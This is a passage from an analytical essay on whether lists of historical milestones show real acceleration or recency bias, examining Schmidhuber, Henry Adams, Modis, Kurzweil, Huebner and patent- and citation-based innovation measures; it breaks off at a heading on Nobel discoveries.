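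Schmidhuber's choice of recent events also changed. In the 2006 list, he includes a mathematical theory of universal AI, to which he and his colleagues had contributed, and asks whether people will later consider it a milestone. The later timeline doesn't mention the theory. Its entry for around 1990 includes his team's early work on neural networks, the basis of successful products by the time he wrote the timeline. In the 2022 history, he describes the same process across the field. He writes that a history of AI from the 1980s would have emphasized theorem proving and expert systems, and one from the early 2000s would have emphasized other techniques that neural networks have since overtaken.

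### Henry Adams and the year 1921

Henry Adams, an American historian and grandson of President John Quincy Adams, calculated when human thought would reach its limit. His calculation can test the argument that an imaginary historian of 1525 only illustrates. It appears in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay he dated 1 January 1909, which his brother Brooks published posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919).

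Adams borrowed the idea of phases from chemistry. Ice turns into water and then steam at critical points, and he supposed that human thought also changed form abruptly. Its "mechanical" phase began around 1600 with Galileo, Francis Bacon and Descartes. He suggested it ended around 1900, when electricity, magnetism and radium forced physicists to think in new ways.

Adams calculated how long the other phases should last using what he called the law of squares, in which the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before it. The mechanical phase lasted 300 years, so the religious phase before it must have lasted 300 squared, or 90,000 years. The electric phase after it would last about 17.5 years, until 1917. An "ethereal" phase of about four years would then bring thought to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

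Adams allowed that the mechanical phase might need another fifty or a hundred years. He calculated that if it lasted until 2000, the limit would come around 2025. The table also includes the results for 1950 and for 1870, when the dynamo was coming into use and, Adams thought, the mechanical phase might already have ended.

| End of mechanical phase | Electric phase | Ethereal phase | Limit of thought |
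|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 16 years | 4 years | 1890 |
| 1900 | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| 1950 | 19 years | 4 years | 1973 |
| 2000 | 20 years | 4 years | About 2025 |

The limit always comes 20 to 25 years after the end of the mechanical phase, so its date depends almost entirely on when the observer thinks that phase ended. Adams preferred a date in his own recent past, which put the limit 12 years ahead, as one would expect if the limit were an artifact of perspective. But his other date for the limit was 116 years ahead, only 15 years before Schmidhuber's, so someone who believes the convergence is real could also cite him.

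Neither answer deserves much weight, because the law of squares gives different results in different units. The mechanical phase lasted 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the next phase would last 60 months, or five years instead of 17. The ethereal phase would last about eight months, and the limit would have come before 1906, three years before Adams finished the essay. He also found a limit only because he stopped after the ethereal phase. If he had kept taking square roots, the lengths of the phases would have approached one year instead of zero, and the sequence would never have ended.

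Adams was modest about these figures, writing that a historian might guess "merely for the amusement of guessing" and that physicists would have to supply the proper values. Brooks recalled that his brother loved paradox, but insisted that he never trifled with serious subjects.

Only some of his recent turning points have held up. Today's lists of milestones still include electricity and the new physics of around 1900. He named the final phase of human thought after the ether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light, but physicists were already abandoning the idea.

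### Did earlier observers see real acceleration?

Adams may have seen acceleration because change was accelerating. Between 1800 and 1900, world population grew from about 1 billion to 1.6 billion, and steam power and the telegraph changed how people worked and communicated. Korotayev argues that development on Earth accelerated for about 4 billion years, until the early 1970s. If so, any observer who reported acceleration before then was right, and such reports are not evidence that the acceleration was an effect of the observer's position in time.

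Adams claimed that the force at society's disposal was "fully a thousand times greater" in 1900 than in 1800, by any scientific standard. But the size of the increase depends on what is measured. World coal output grew roughly sixtyfold over the century, while total energy use, including firewood, only about doubled. Something that has barely begun at the start of a period will always show spectacular growth by the end. An observer who measures change by the newest source of power will therefore find rapid acceleration in almost any age, even when the growth in that source is real.

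*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) places Adams with Kurzweil among writers who tried to explain acceleration with a single law of nature. It also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957, on an approaching "essential singularity in the history of the race". The French priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, from whom Schmidhuber took the term omega point, expected humanity to reach a new level at that point. Neither von Neumann nor Teilhard named a year that could be compared with 2040, so their claims are harder to test.

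Looking for people who predicted a culmination also produces a biased sample. Adams mentions that the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who lived through much of the same acceleration, foresaw a long stationary period. Adams noticed a different kind of self-centredness in another nineteenth-century philosopher, Auguste Comte, who divided the history of thought into stages and, as Adams put it, went through several of them "before arriving at himself". Comte's last stage was his own philosophy, much as Schmidhuber's latest entries include his own research, but placing oneself at the end of a sequence is not the same as expecting the sequence to speed up.

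A wrong prediction of the omega point's date doesn't prove that the observer's memory was biased toward recent events. The nineteenth century may have been a real burst of change, and anyone who extrapolates from such a burst will predict the omega point too early.

Schmidhuber's list suggests a better way to compare the two explanations. Someone in 1525 who accepted its entries up to 1400 would see a last gap of 640 years, from 760 to 1400, and would predict a convergence in 2040. Someone in 1909 would see a last gap of 160 years, from 1720 to 1880, and would also predict 2040. If history were converging on that date, earlier observers who divided it up as Schmidhuber does should all have found the same omega point.

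The imagined historian of 1525 reaches 1540 instead because he divides his own century more finely. Schmidhuber says people have mostly forgotten the other events such a historian would have considered important. But printing, the discovery of America and the Reformation are still well known, and Schmidhuber puts printing, the voyages of exploration and the Reformation in a single entry. The historian may have been right that all three were important and still have been misled by counting them separately.

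A compiler in the year 2500 might likewise see steam engines, electricity, computers and the Web as parts of one industrial transformation and date it to around 1860, halfway between Schmidhuber's entries for 1720 and 2000. The last two gaps between milestones would then be 640 and 460 years, and the formula used for the historian of 1525 would put the omega point around the year 3000.

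## Combining many lists to remove individual bias

Modis and Kurzweil both responded to the charge of bias by collecting more lists. Combining lists reduces errors that differ from one compiler to the next, such as one compiler's preference for dinosaurs and another's for fossil apes, but it doesn't remove errors that all compilers make in the same direction. Recency bias may be largely of this second kind, because the compilers all live at about the same time.

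### Personal errors and shared errors

Suppose four people compile lists covering an early and a recent period of equal length, and the true rate of milestones was the same in both. Each compiler's tastes multiply the ratio of recent to early entries by a different factor. The last column adds a bias that all four share.

| Compiler | Recent entries per early entry, personal errors only | With a shared eightfold bias |
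|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 |
| B | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| C | 1.25 | 10 |
| D | 2 | 16 |
| Average | 1 | 8 |

(The averages are geometric means, which suit ratios: multiply the four numbers and take the fourth root.)

If the lists contain only personal errors, their average is right even though no single list is. When they share the bias, all four show acceleration, and so does their average. Adding a hundred more compilers would make the figure of 8 more precise but would not move it closer to 1.

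Comparing the lists doesn't reveal the shared bias either. D's ratio is four times A's in both columns, because a factor common to both lists cancels out. Close agreement between lists therefore means that personal errors are small, but the shared bias could still be any size.

Real errors are probably somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between two compilers' errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), then N lists are worth only

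N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Thirteen lists with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.9, and an unlimited number would be worth 2. To measure ρ for milestone lists, someone would have to know what the correct list was.

In the equation for listed density, r is almost the same for every compiler, because they all depend on the same surviving record. Part of s varies from person to person, since a specialist in fossil apes will pick more fossil apes, but compilers living in the same era share a preference for it. Compilers working in the same decade also lack the same hindsight, so they will include many of the same undeserving entries, f.

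### From thirteen lists to 28 milestones

After critics questioned the 20 milestones from his brainstorming session, Modis searched the Internet for phrases like "Major Events in the History of". Many of the results were timelines for classroom assignments. He settled on twelve sources, including Sagan's calendar, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, added a list of his own, and then combined the lists.

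1. He pooled all the dates. His paper gives a total of 302, although the lists in its appendix add up to 283.
2. He sorted the dates into time slots that get longer going back, and chose the slots so that each contained one cluster of dates.
3. He used the peak of each cluster to date a "canonical" milestone, which gave him 28.
4. He calculated complexity from the gaps on each list, then rescaled the lists so that they contributed equal totals over equal periods. Without this step, a compiler who divided a period finely would have seemed to find more complexity in it.
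5. He averaged the results at each milestone and used the spread between lists as the margin of error.

The rescaling in step 4 adjusts for differences in how finely compilers divide history. It can't help if all of them divide recent history more finely than ancient history.

The time slots have a larger effect. The table below counts the 283 dates in the appendix by age, with dates on a boundary in the older group.

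| Years ago | Dates on the 13 lists | Lists with a date in this range | Canonical milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion or more | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| 1–10 billion | 69 | 10 | 3 |
| 100 million–1 billion | 62 | 10 | 3 |
| 10–100 million | 24 | 9 | 3 |
| 1–10 million | 50 | 12 | 2 |
| 100,000–1 million | 19 | 8 | 4 |
| 10,000–100,000 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 17 | 6 | 3 |
| 100–1,000 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
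| Under 100 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Modis grouped 69 dates between 1 and 10 billion years ago into three milestones, and ten dates between 100 and 1,000 years ago into another three. Three milestones in each tenfold range of ages are spread almost perfectly evenly along a logarithmic timeline, the pattern that produces Korotayev's curve. Much of that curve's excellent fit may therefore come from the slots Modis used to group the dates. He says his choice of slots was not arbitrary, because it became obvious once he had plotted the dates on ordinary timelines with slots of various sizes.

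The original dates were already crowded toward the present before they were grouped into slots. If the lists covered all periods equally and their dates were evenly spread in time, each tenfold range would contain ten times as many dates as the next younger one, but the actual counts are far from that. The slots made the crowding steeper. The density of canonical milestones rises 10 million-fold between the range of 1–10 billion years ago and the range of 100–1,000 years ago. The density of the original dates rises only 1.4 million-fold, or 2.9 million-fold after allowing for the smaller number of lists that reach the younger range.

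Another weakness is that the clusters group entries by date rather than by event. Four lists put the extinction that ended the age of dinosaurs at 65 or 66 million years ago, but the canonical milestone that includes it is dated to 54.6 million years ago because early primates and other mammals fall into the same cluster. Mistakes can also support the wrong milestone. The list from Jean Heidmann's book *Cosmic Odyssey* puts the invention of writing 40,000 years ago, about eight times as long ago as most of the others do. Averaging all the dates for writing would have diluted this error. Sorting by date instead places it near the earliest rock art, where it appears to support a milestone around that time.

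### How independent were the compilers?

The twelve sources had different aims, which counts in their favour. Only Boyer and Modis set out to name the most significant milestones in the history of the universe. Sagan and the museum wanted to put events into perspective, and others were writing about early galaxies or human fossils. An author cataloguing extinct apes had no obvious reason to make history appear to speed up.

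But Modis assigned the exact dates for Sagan, the museum and Boyer, which together with his own list make up 115 of the 283 dates, or 41 per cent. He had little choice with Sagan's calendar, where each day corresponds to a known number of years, but more with Boyer's list. Boyer and Sagan both have "first humans" at 2.6 million years ago and "widespread use of stone tools" at 1.7 million. Because Modis dated both lists, these matches don't show that the two compilers agreed independently.

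Some of the other lists are extracts from books. The list attributed to the archaeologist Göran Burenhult comes from a volume he edited on early humans, so somebody, presumably Modis, had to decide which of its many dates were milestones. Modis also acknowledges that the other twelve lists influenced his own to some extent, so his list partly counts their events a second time.

All the sources also date from the last few decades of the twentieth century and draw on much the same fossils, rocks and dating methods. When several of them put the oldest fossils at about 3.5 billion years ago, their agreement reflects good shared evidence. But equally important events that left no evidence would be missing from every list, so agreement between the lists can't show whether there were any.

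### The thin recent end

Eight of the thirteen lists have no dated event from the last thousand years, not counting the final entries "Present" and "Us" in two of them. This doesn't fit the idea that compilers favour recent events, but the lists' subjects explain most of it. Burenhult's book stops at 10,000 BC, and the physicists John Barrow and Joseph Silk were writing about the early universe, so they didn't leave out the steam engine because they thought it unimportant.

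Combining lists therefore does least to remove individual bias from the most recent milestones, which matter most to the forecasts. Of the five dates less than 100 years old, two are "Present" and "Us", and one is Sagan's catch-all entry for modern science and technology. The other two come from Modis's own list, one for DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, and one for the Internet and the human genome. The canonical milestone for modern physics, 100 years ago, has some support from Boyer, who listed a "remarkable understanding of nature", but Modis chose the date for that entry too.

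If a milestone appears on only one list, its margin of error can't be estimated from the spread of dates between lists. Modis writes that he "arbitrarily" gave such milestones the average error of the others. This treats one person's opinion as about as reliable as a cluster of dates from several sources.

The assumed error could determine which curve fits better. Modis compared his two curves using chi-square, which divides each distance between the data and a curve by its margin of error, then adds up the squares. A lower score means a better fit, and the logistic curve scored 20.2 against 28.3 for the exponential. By his later account, the two curves differ mainly at the last point. If the whole difference of 8.1 came from that point, doubling the assumed error would cut it to about 2, and neither curve would fit much better than the other. Modis warned that chi-square left out some uncertainties,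 including disputed dates and the unequal importance of milestones.

### Kurzweil's fifteen lists

Kurzweil's best-known reply to the charge of bias is in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, available from The Kurzweil Library as *The Six Epochs* (2005). He writes that the straight line in his own chart "does not depend on my particular selection of events", and supports this with a second chart that plots the gaps between milestones on fifteen lists together. The points form a thicker line than his own, which he attributes to the lists' different dates and selection criteria, but he considers the overall trend "very clear". A third chart shows Modis's canonical milestones, which Kurzweil describes as the same progression with the noise removed.

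The text gives the *Britannica*, the museum and Sagan as example sources, and the legend of the second chart names all fifteen. Thirteen of them are the lists in Modis's 2002 paper. The fourteenth is by Richard Coren, whose data Modis reprinted and analysed in an appendix to that paper, and the fifteenth is a 2003 list by Modis. Kurzweil's collection therefore adds almost nothing to Modis's. The third chart mostly summarises the second, so it can't serve as further confirmation.

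It is also hard to tell whether Kurzweil's list is independent of the rest. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, calls the list's source "entirely obscure". He found Kurzweil's list slightly more convincing than the canonical one but analysed the canonical one because Modis had published its dates.

The chart's logarithmic axes make the lists look more alike than they are. Between 1 and 10 million years ago, Tobias's list has sixteen entries with an average gap of 420,000 years, while the biochemist David Nelson's has two, 3.3 million years apart. Milestones are eight times as frequent in Tobias's list as in Nelson's, but on an axis that runs from 10 years to 10 billion, a factor of eight takes up only a tenth of the height.

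Kurzweil is right that his own tastes did not produce the trend, because milestones also get closer together toward the present in lists by palaeontologists and museum staff. But he then concludes that order and complexity are growing exponentially, which follows only if the errors the compilers share are small too.

Modis had supplied most of the data. In the abstract of *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2005), he accuses Kurzweil and his followers of neglecting scientific practices such as checking data meticulously and estimating uncertainties.

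### A separate list from Moscow

Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, provides a better example of independent work. He presented his own list of turning points in 2003. According to Korotayev, who corresponded with both men, Panov and Modis didn't know about each other's projects and used entirely different sources. Modis lists ten milestones between 400 million and 150,000 years ago and Panov lists seven, and Korotayev describes the correlation between them as "really weak".

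Yet nearly the same curve fits both lists, with an end date of 2029 for Modis's and 2027 for Panov's. Korotayev had many complaints about how both men selected and dated their milestones, and says he started taking their calculations seriously only when he saw this match.

The match is less persuasive than it looks, because the lists produce the same curve from different events. Independent lists of the same turning points would suggest that those events stand out in the record. When the events differ, the curves may match only because the events are spaced in the same way. Over the stretch that Korotayev compares, each of Modis's milestones is on average 2.2 times as old as the next, and each of Panov's is 2.9 times as old. A roughly constant ratio is enough to produce the curve, as with even scattering.

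Even the similar dates are not very surprising, since both men were working shortly after 2000 and an evenly scattered list converges near the time of writing. Korotayev himself advises against taking such close agreement too seriously.

### Choosing events by a rule

A compiler could also state in advance what counts as a milestone instead of averaging opinions. Coren tried this in *The Evolutionary Trajectory* (1998), which treats evolution as a history of information transfer and identifies thirteen "critical transitions", from the big bang to digital electronics. After a reviewer of his 2002 paper pointed out the book, Modis fitted his logistic curve to Coren's dates and found that the rate of change peaked around 1860 instead of 1990. He called the agreement exceptionally good for such a short list, but said it had to be fortuitous because short lists generally agreed much less well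 with his result. Although tiny relative to the age of the universe, the 130-year difference is large when judging whether change is slowing down now.

Coren's rule still left him plenty of choice. Six of his thirteen transitions are the appearance of mammals, apes and their relatives, the human family, the genus *Homo*, archaic *Homo sapiens* and modern humans. These groups are nested, so their dates bunch up toward the present, as the cow's do. He skipped the primates, the order between mammals and apes. It isn't clear why the apes mark a critical step in information transfer and the primates don't, but omitting the primates keeps the spacing regular. On Coren's list each transition is between 3.6 and 7 times as old as the next. Primates, at about 60 million years, would have split one of those steps into two much smaller ones, with ratios of 2.9 and 1.8.

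The last two dates fit the pattern for a different reason. Coren counts back from the year 2140, which makes printing 695 years old and digital electronics 195, a ratio of 3.6. Counting from 2000 would make them 555 and 55 years old, a ratio of 10, and the final step would no longer fit.

Other writers have based their rules on energy. Robert Aunger proposed in 2007 that a major transition is a move from one steady level of energy flow to a higher one. LePoire combines energy with the way information is stored, and his table shows how flexible such a rule can be. Primates qualify because a varied diet, including fruit, provided more energy for the brain, and computers because they let people use energy more efficiently, so getting more energy and needing less both count. The entry for the commercial revolution, 1,500 years ago, lists financial and mechanical techniques but no new source of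 energy, while sailing ships, which gave people a large new supply of energy, have no entry.

Rules of this sort do not even determine how many main periods there were. LePoire divides the history of life into three, according to whether DNA, brains or writing carried the information. He notes that Grinin, Korotayev and Markov use two, biological and social.

A stated criterion makes a list easier to criticize, since readers can point to events that should have qualified. It removes the compiler's discretion only if it specifies what to measure and how large a change counts. For example, the criterion could be that each doubling of energy use per person counts as a milestone. But the dates would then come straight from a graph of energy use, so the list would add no information to the graph.

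### Asking Nobel laureates

For his 2025 paper on human history, Modis again tried to make his choice of milestones less subjective. He emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences and assembled 128 milestones. Most came from four sets: Sagan's calendar, Boyer's list, a list by Modis and the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and 25 milestones that ChatGPT generated and Modis checked and edited.

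Modis also names four scientists who contributed milestones: the Nobel laureates John Walker, a biochemist, and Peter Ratcliffe, a physician; Pierre Darriulat, a former research director at the particle physics laboratory CERN; and the chemical engineer Athanasios Konstantopoulos. Each saw Modis's list and suggested one or two additions. If the four main sets contributed all their entries, 47 from Sagan and 25 from each of the others, the scientists supplied only six of the 128 milestones.

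Modis writes that the four scientists "tacitly approved" the list. Their approval makes an obvious mistake less likely, since an eminent biochemist would probably have objected if a major biological event had been missing. It is much weaker evidence that the selection is unbiased, because people shown a finished list tend to think of things to add and are unlikely to rebuild it from scratch. If Modis had asked each scientist for a complete list before showing them his own, he could have seen how far they agreed.

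ChatGPT is a doubtful source of independent judgement too. It learned from mostly modern text, including many timelines like the ones Modis had already used, so its list probably reproduces the biases modern writers share.

Modis repeated his analysis with only the 56 "major" milestones, meaning events that appear at least twice in the collection. The forecast for the next milestone moved only from 2052 to 2050. But this was not an independent test, because the major milestones are part of the full set of 128 and, as he explains, strongly influence its dates. He had also compiled or edited two of the four main sets, so two mentions of an event could both have come from sets he had worked on.

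The newest milestone, the AI of 2023, again has the narrowest support. Sagan published his calendar in the 1970s and Boyer drew up his list before 2002, so neither could have included it. Its place on the list depends on ChatGPT, the four scientists and Modis himself.

In his 2026 paper, Modis cites the 2025 analysis as the origin of the 14 milestones and says that world-renowned scientists, including Nobel laureates, "corroborated" the inputs. "Corroborated" is a strong word for six suggestions and tacit approval. He is more cautious in the same paper about the method as a whole, describing it as approximate and intended mainly as a "heuristic indicator" of complexity.

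## Cut-off dates, equal-age comparisons and measures that need no list

Adding more lists can't remove a bias that all compilers share, so some researchers have changed their methods. They leave out recent events, judge each event the same number of years after it happened, or replace lists with other data, such as estimates of world population. None of these remedies deals with every source of recency bias, and several have produced evidence that innovation is slowing.

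### Stopping in 1950

In *Human accomplishment* (2003), the American political scientist Charles Murray used reference works to measure achievement in the arts and sciences from 800 BC to 1950. He stopped at 1950 to limit what the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton calls epochcentric bias, the tendency to give recent work more recognition. Murray claimed that the cut-off "avoids the worst" of this bias (quoted in nomagicpill's *Analysis and review of Murray's Human Accomplishment*). He added that recent achievements did not make up a large enough share of his total for the bias to matter.

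As further precautions, Murray consulted many reference works for each field and counted a person as significant only if at least half of the qualified sources mentioned them, a threshold he conceded was arbitrary. According to The Atlas Society's *Charles Murray's Human Accomplishment* (2010), he also adjusted for sources that covered different periods. His sources yielded 8,759 events, of which 1,560 counted as significant.

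The 50 per cent rule removes the personal tastes of individual authors, much as combining lists does. The cut-off guards against judging events too early, since every event in the book was at least 53 years old when the book came out. That is longer than biologists took to notice Mendel's work. In the equation for listed density, the cut-off should make f, the rate of undeserving entries, much smaller.

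But neither precaution does much about capture probability. Suppose that the chance of listing an event is inversely proportional to its age, as in Schmidhuber's equal-memory rule. In 2003, an event from 1950 was 53 years old and one from 800 BC was about 2,800, so the later event was still 53 times as likely to be listed, creating a false 53-fold acceleration. If the list had continued until events were only 14 years old, the false acceleration would have been 200-fold.

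A cut-off date also cannot make up for lost works. Publishers Weekly objected that some cultures lost many of their works or had no tradition of naming authors, and that the reference books favoured the West.

Reference works can also give too much weight to the distant past. *How good were the ancient greats?* (2015) argues that the greatest philosophers should be distributed across history roughly in line with population, which would put most of them in recent centuries. But rankings put Plato and Aristotle at the top. In Murray's tables, Aristotle ranks first in Western philosophy and second in biology, after Darwin. This may be a bias in favour of founders, or founders may have had more influence, since formal logic, for example, could only be invented once. Excluding recent entries doesn't remove the effect in either case.

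nomagicpill considers using reference works from different periods to balance the bias, but rejects the idea because a book from 1930 would leave out the following twenty years. That is a problem for a ranking of all human achievement. It would be no problem for measuring the bias. A researcher could compare how many entries a book from 1930 gives to 1830–1880 with how many a book from 1980 gives to 1880–1930. Both periods were 50 to 100 years old when the books appeared. The later book's coverage of 1830–1880 would then show how many events had dropped out as they aged.

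### Huebner's declining rate of innovation

Murray found that accomplishment per head in the West had declined since the late nineteenth century, even though the number of recorded achievements had risen. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, reached a similar result without using a cut-off date.

Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, used a reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, *The History of Science and Technology*, which lists 8,583 important events. He took the 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages, divided the number in each year by world population and fitted a modified bell curve:

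r = 15.11 · P^0.3078 · exp(−0.00001732 · [P^0.3078 · (t − 1832)]²)

Here r is the number of events per year per billion people, t is the year and P is world population in billions. The curve peaks in 1873. Huebner concluded that technology had reached about 85 per cent of an economic limit, beyond which further advances would not be worth their cost.

The table shows the values his equation gives with rounded population figures. The last column multiplies the rate by the population.

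| Year | World population (billions) | Events per year per billion people | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.61 | 10 | 6 |
| 1873 | 1.4 | 16 | 23 |
| 1950 | 2.5 | 13 | 33 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 9 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6 | 36 |

The same curve therefore shows inventiveness per person falling for more than a century, while the number of events per year rises for most of that time. Huebner acknowledges that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth. The fall in the annual total after 1980 may come from the curve rather than the data. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) gives the current rate as seven events per billion people, which would be about 43 a year.

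Huebner's argument depends on the reference book's compilers having applied the same standard to every period. They evidently didn't, since they list 37 events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner answers that deleting such minor entries would make the decline steeper. He is right that a preference for recent events can't produce a decline. The compilers could have produced one only by missing important recent developments or dividing earlier ones more finely.

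John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, argued that something like this had happened. He told Adler that progress increasingly takes place "under the hood", in computing processes that people no longer notice as innovations. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey 2005) illustrates the point with the Model T and the Toyota Prius, which both count as automobiles but contain very different technology. Huebner replied that a development historians of technology don't notice is probably minor.

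That reply is too hasty, because some important work goes unnoticed for a long time. But Smart's argument is hard to test, because it can explain away any decline in visible innovation. It would need independent evidence that the hidden improvements had large effects, such as measurements of the two cars' fuel use, safety or cost.

Kurzweil objected that Huebner's events were an arbitrary list with "no basis as a measure of innovation". The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the fifteen lists in his own book. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, suggested measuring capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation, and noted that only some of these had grown exponentially. This avoids deciding what counts as an event, but someone still has to choose which capabilities to measure. That choice affects the result, since airliners have barely got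 faster in fifty years while computing has become vastly cheaper.

Huebner also used patents, which don't depend on a historian's choice of events. Patents granted to US residents, divided by the US population, peaked in 1916. By Bailey's account, the rate had halved by 1985 and recovered to 75 per cent of its peak by 1999. Smart said that newer figures put it at 95 per cent. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* points out that patent law changed a great deal over the period, so the fall and the recovery may not reflect how much people were inventing.

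The same article reports a correlation coefficient of 0.865 between Huebner's rates and Murray's figures, which makes the decline less likely to be an oddity of one reference book. But both men relied on modern reference works, whose authors may share blind spots.

In 2024, Huebner's curve falls below three events per billion people, the highest rate he found for the Dark Ages. With a world population of about eight billion, that rate would still mean 24 important events a year. Testing the forecast would require a new edition of the reference book, with recent entries chosen by the old standard, and it would take decades before anyone could judge those entries fairly.

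### Events per person and events per year

Huebner divided by population because he wanted to know how innovative an average person was. Claims that history is accelerating are usually about how much happens in a year. The two rates can move in opposite directions. If population quadruples while the number of milestones per person halves, the number per year doubles.

Even if people never become more inventive, a growing population will make milestones arrive faster. Suppose humanity produces one milestone for every 10 billion person-years, where a person-year is one person living for one year. The population figures below are approximate.

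| Year | World population | Years between milestones |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 2,500 |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 59 |
| 1800 | 1 billion | 10 |
| 2000 | 6.1 billion | 1.6 |

The gap between milestones shrinks about 1,500-fold although the rate per person stays constant. Dividing by population would therefore hide the acceleration, which is real, since someone living in 2000 would see many more milestones in a lifetime than someone living in AD 1.

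But a constant rate per person is an assumption. Isolated groups may invent the same thing independently, as several did with agriculture, and a milestone list may count these inventions as one milestone. Later inventions may also take more work. New Things Under the Sun's *Science is getting harder* cites research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showing that it takes more and more research effort to keep computer chips, crop yields and health care improving at the same pace.

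Huebner considered dividing by income per head as well. World income per head grew 2.55 times as much as population did in the twentieth century, so his rate would have fallen further by that factor. The adjusted rate might indicate how much innovation a richer world gets for its resources, but the number of events in each year would be the same.

### Judging every patent after ten years

A cut-off gives all events a minimum age, but there has still been much more time for the importance of older ones to become clear. An equal-age comparison gives every event the same amount of time. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) did this for US patents by comparing the text of each patent with the text of patents filed shortly before and after it. Their data covered more than nine million patents from 1840 to 2010.

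Their measure rests on the idea that an important patent differs from what came before and resembles what came after:

importance = similarity to patents filed in the next 10 years / similarity to patents filed in the previous 5 years

A computer scores the similarity of two patents from 0, if they have no words in common, to 1, if they use the same words in the same proportions. Rare words count for more than common ones. Kelly and colleagues measure how rare a word is by looking only at patents granted before the earlier of the two:

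weight of a word = log(number of earlier patents / (1 + number of earlier patents containing the word))

This avoids a problem with hindsight. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor was one of the first to use the phrase "alternating current". So many later patents used it that, measured over the whole collection, the phrase looks ordinary and Tesla's patent seems unoriginal. If nine of the roughly 382,000 patents before Tesla's contained the phrase, its weight at that point would be about 10.5. If 50,000 of the first five million patents contained it, its weight by 1990 would be only 4.6.

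The researchers illustrate the method by counting, for each patent, the other patents filed within five years of it that have a similarity to it of at least 0.5.

| Patent | Close predecessors | Close successors |
|---|---|---|
| Elias Howe's sewing machine | None | 16 |
| Thomas Edison's film projector | 2 | 12 |
| An early telegraph patent by Alexander Graham Bell | 4 | 11 |
| A cover for petroleum lamps, chosen at random | 7 | 5 |

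The full score adds up the similarity to every patent in the two windows, not just the close relatives.

The team called a patent a breakthrough if its adjusted score was in the top tenth of scores across the whole period. Breakthroughs per head of the US population rose in three waves, from 1870 to 1880, from 1920 to 1935, and from 1985 onward. This looks like neither steady acceleration nor Huebner's long decline.

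Fixed windows remove the advantage older patents have from more time to gain influence, and the scoring doesn't depend on which inventions a compiler remembers. The method still misses inventions that take longer than ten years to catch on. Morse code and pasteurization both scored in the bottom fifth. If inventors now build on each other's work faster than they did in 1880, a ten-year window will also capture more of a recent patent's influence than of an old one's.

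A larger problem is that the researchers subtract each year's average score from the score of every patent in that year, to correct for changes in language, growth in the number of patents and poor scans of old documents. If every patent in 1990 scored half a point higher than a comparable patent in 1890, the subtraction would remove the difference, whether it came from changes in language or from better inventions. The method is therefore much better at finding patents that stand out from their contemporaries than at showing whether inventions in general became more important.

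The index also depends on how readily people apply for patents. If a tenth of all patents counted as breakthroughs every year, doubling patents per head would double the index. Patents per head rose sharply after 1980, and Kelly and colleagues name the growth of software patents as a possible source of error. Some of the third wave may come from this growth in patenting.

The researchers checked their scores against about 250 historically significant patents collected from online lists. On average, the scores ranked these patents above 74 per cent of all patents, compared with 54 per cent for a ranking by number of citations from later patents. The result supports the method, but the patents used for the check were themselves a milestone list compiled with hindsight.

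The comparison with citations also shows that equal windows aren't enough when record-keeping changes. The US patent office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947. Bell's 1876 telephone patent received its first recorded citation in 1956 and had ten by 2018, one fewer than a 2002 patent for a "Method of swinging on a swing", issued to a five-year-old. When the team built their index from citations received within the same ten-year window for every patent, it showed practically no innovation before the 1940s and then a huge rise, largely because record-keeping had improved.

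Newer research casts some doubt on how Kelly and colleagues compared patent texts. In *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024), Ganguli, Lin and colleagues tested several methods against people's judgements of how similar patents were. Recent language models did significantly better than word weights of the general type that Kelly's team had adapted. *Drivers of the decrease of patent similarities from 1976 to 2021* (2022) examines another difficulty, the decline in similarity between patents over time. Subtracting yearly averages removes this drift only if it affects ordinary and outstanding patents equally. Repeating the index with a newer language model would show whether the three waves depend on the original method.

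### When missing references make the past look better

Equal windows are also central to a dispute over whether science has become less disruptive. The CD index measures how far a paper or patent displaces earlier work. A paper scores close to 1 if later papers cite it without also citing its references, and close to −1 if they cite both. Michael Park and colleagues counted five years of citations for every paper and patent, and reported in 2023 that average scores had fallen steeply since the mid-twentieth century.

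*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the decline to incomplete records. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later work can be counted as citing them, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum disruptiveness score of 1. Most of the affected papers and patents do contain references, but these are missing from the database. Such records make up a smaller share of recent work.

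An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that papers with complete records average 0.1 in every period. If 10 per cent of old papers have lost their references and score 1, the average for that period is 0.19. If only 2 per cent of recent papers have lost theirs, the average falls to 0.118. Disruptiveness seems to have dropped by 38 per cent, although the papers themselves are no less disruptive.

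Better records don't always favour the present. Poor records make the past look too empty on milestone lists, but here they would make it look too innovative.

*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), the reply from Park's side, says the critics' own data were worse, with three times as many works without references, including Dr. Seuss and Captain Underpants children's books. It reports that a large decline remained even with the critics' preferred data, measure and exclusions. If so, missing references can't explain the whole decline. The reply also says that nearly 100 studies have found a decline. Many of these use different databases, but databases can share the same gaps, so the studies are not 100 independent confirmations.

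### Comparing Nobel discoveries

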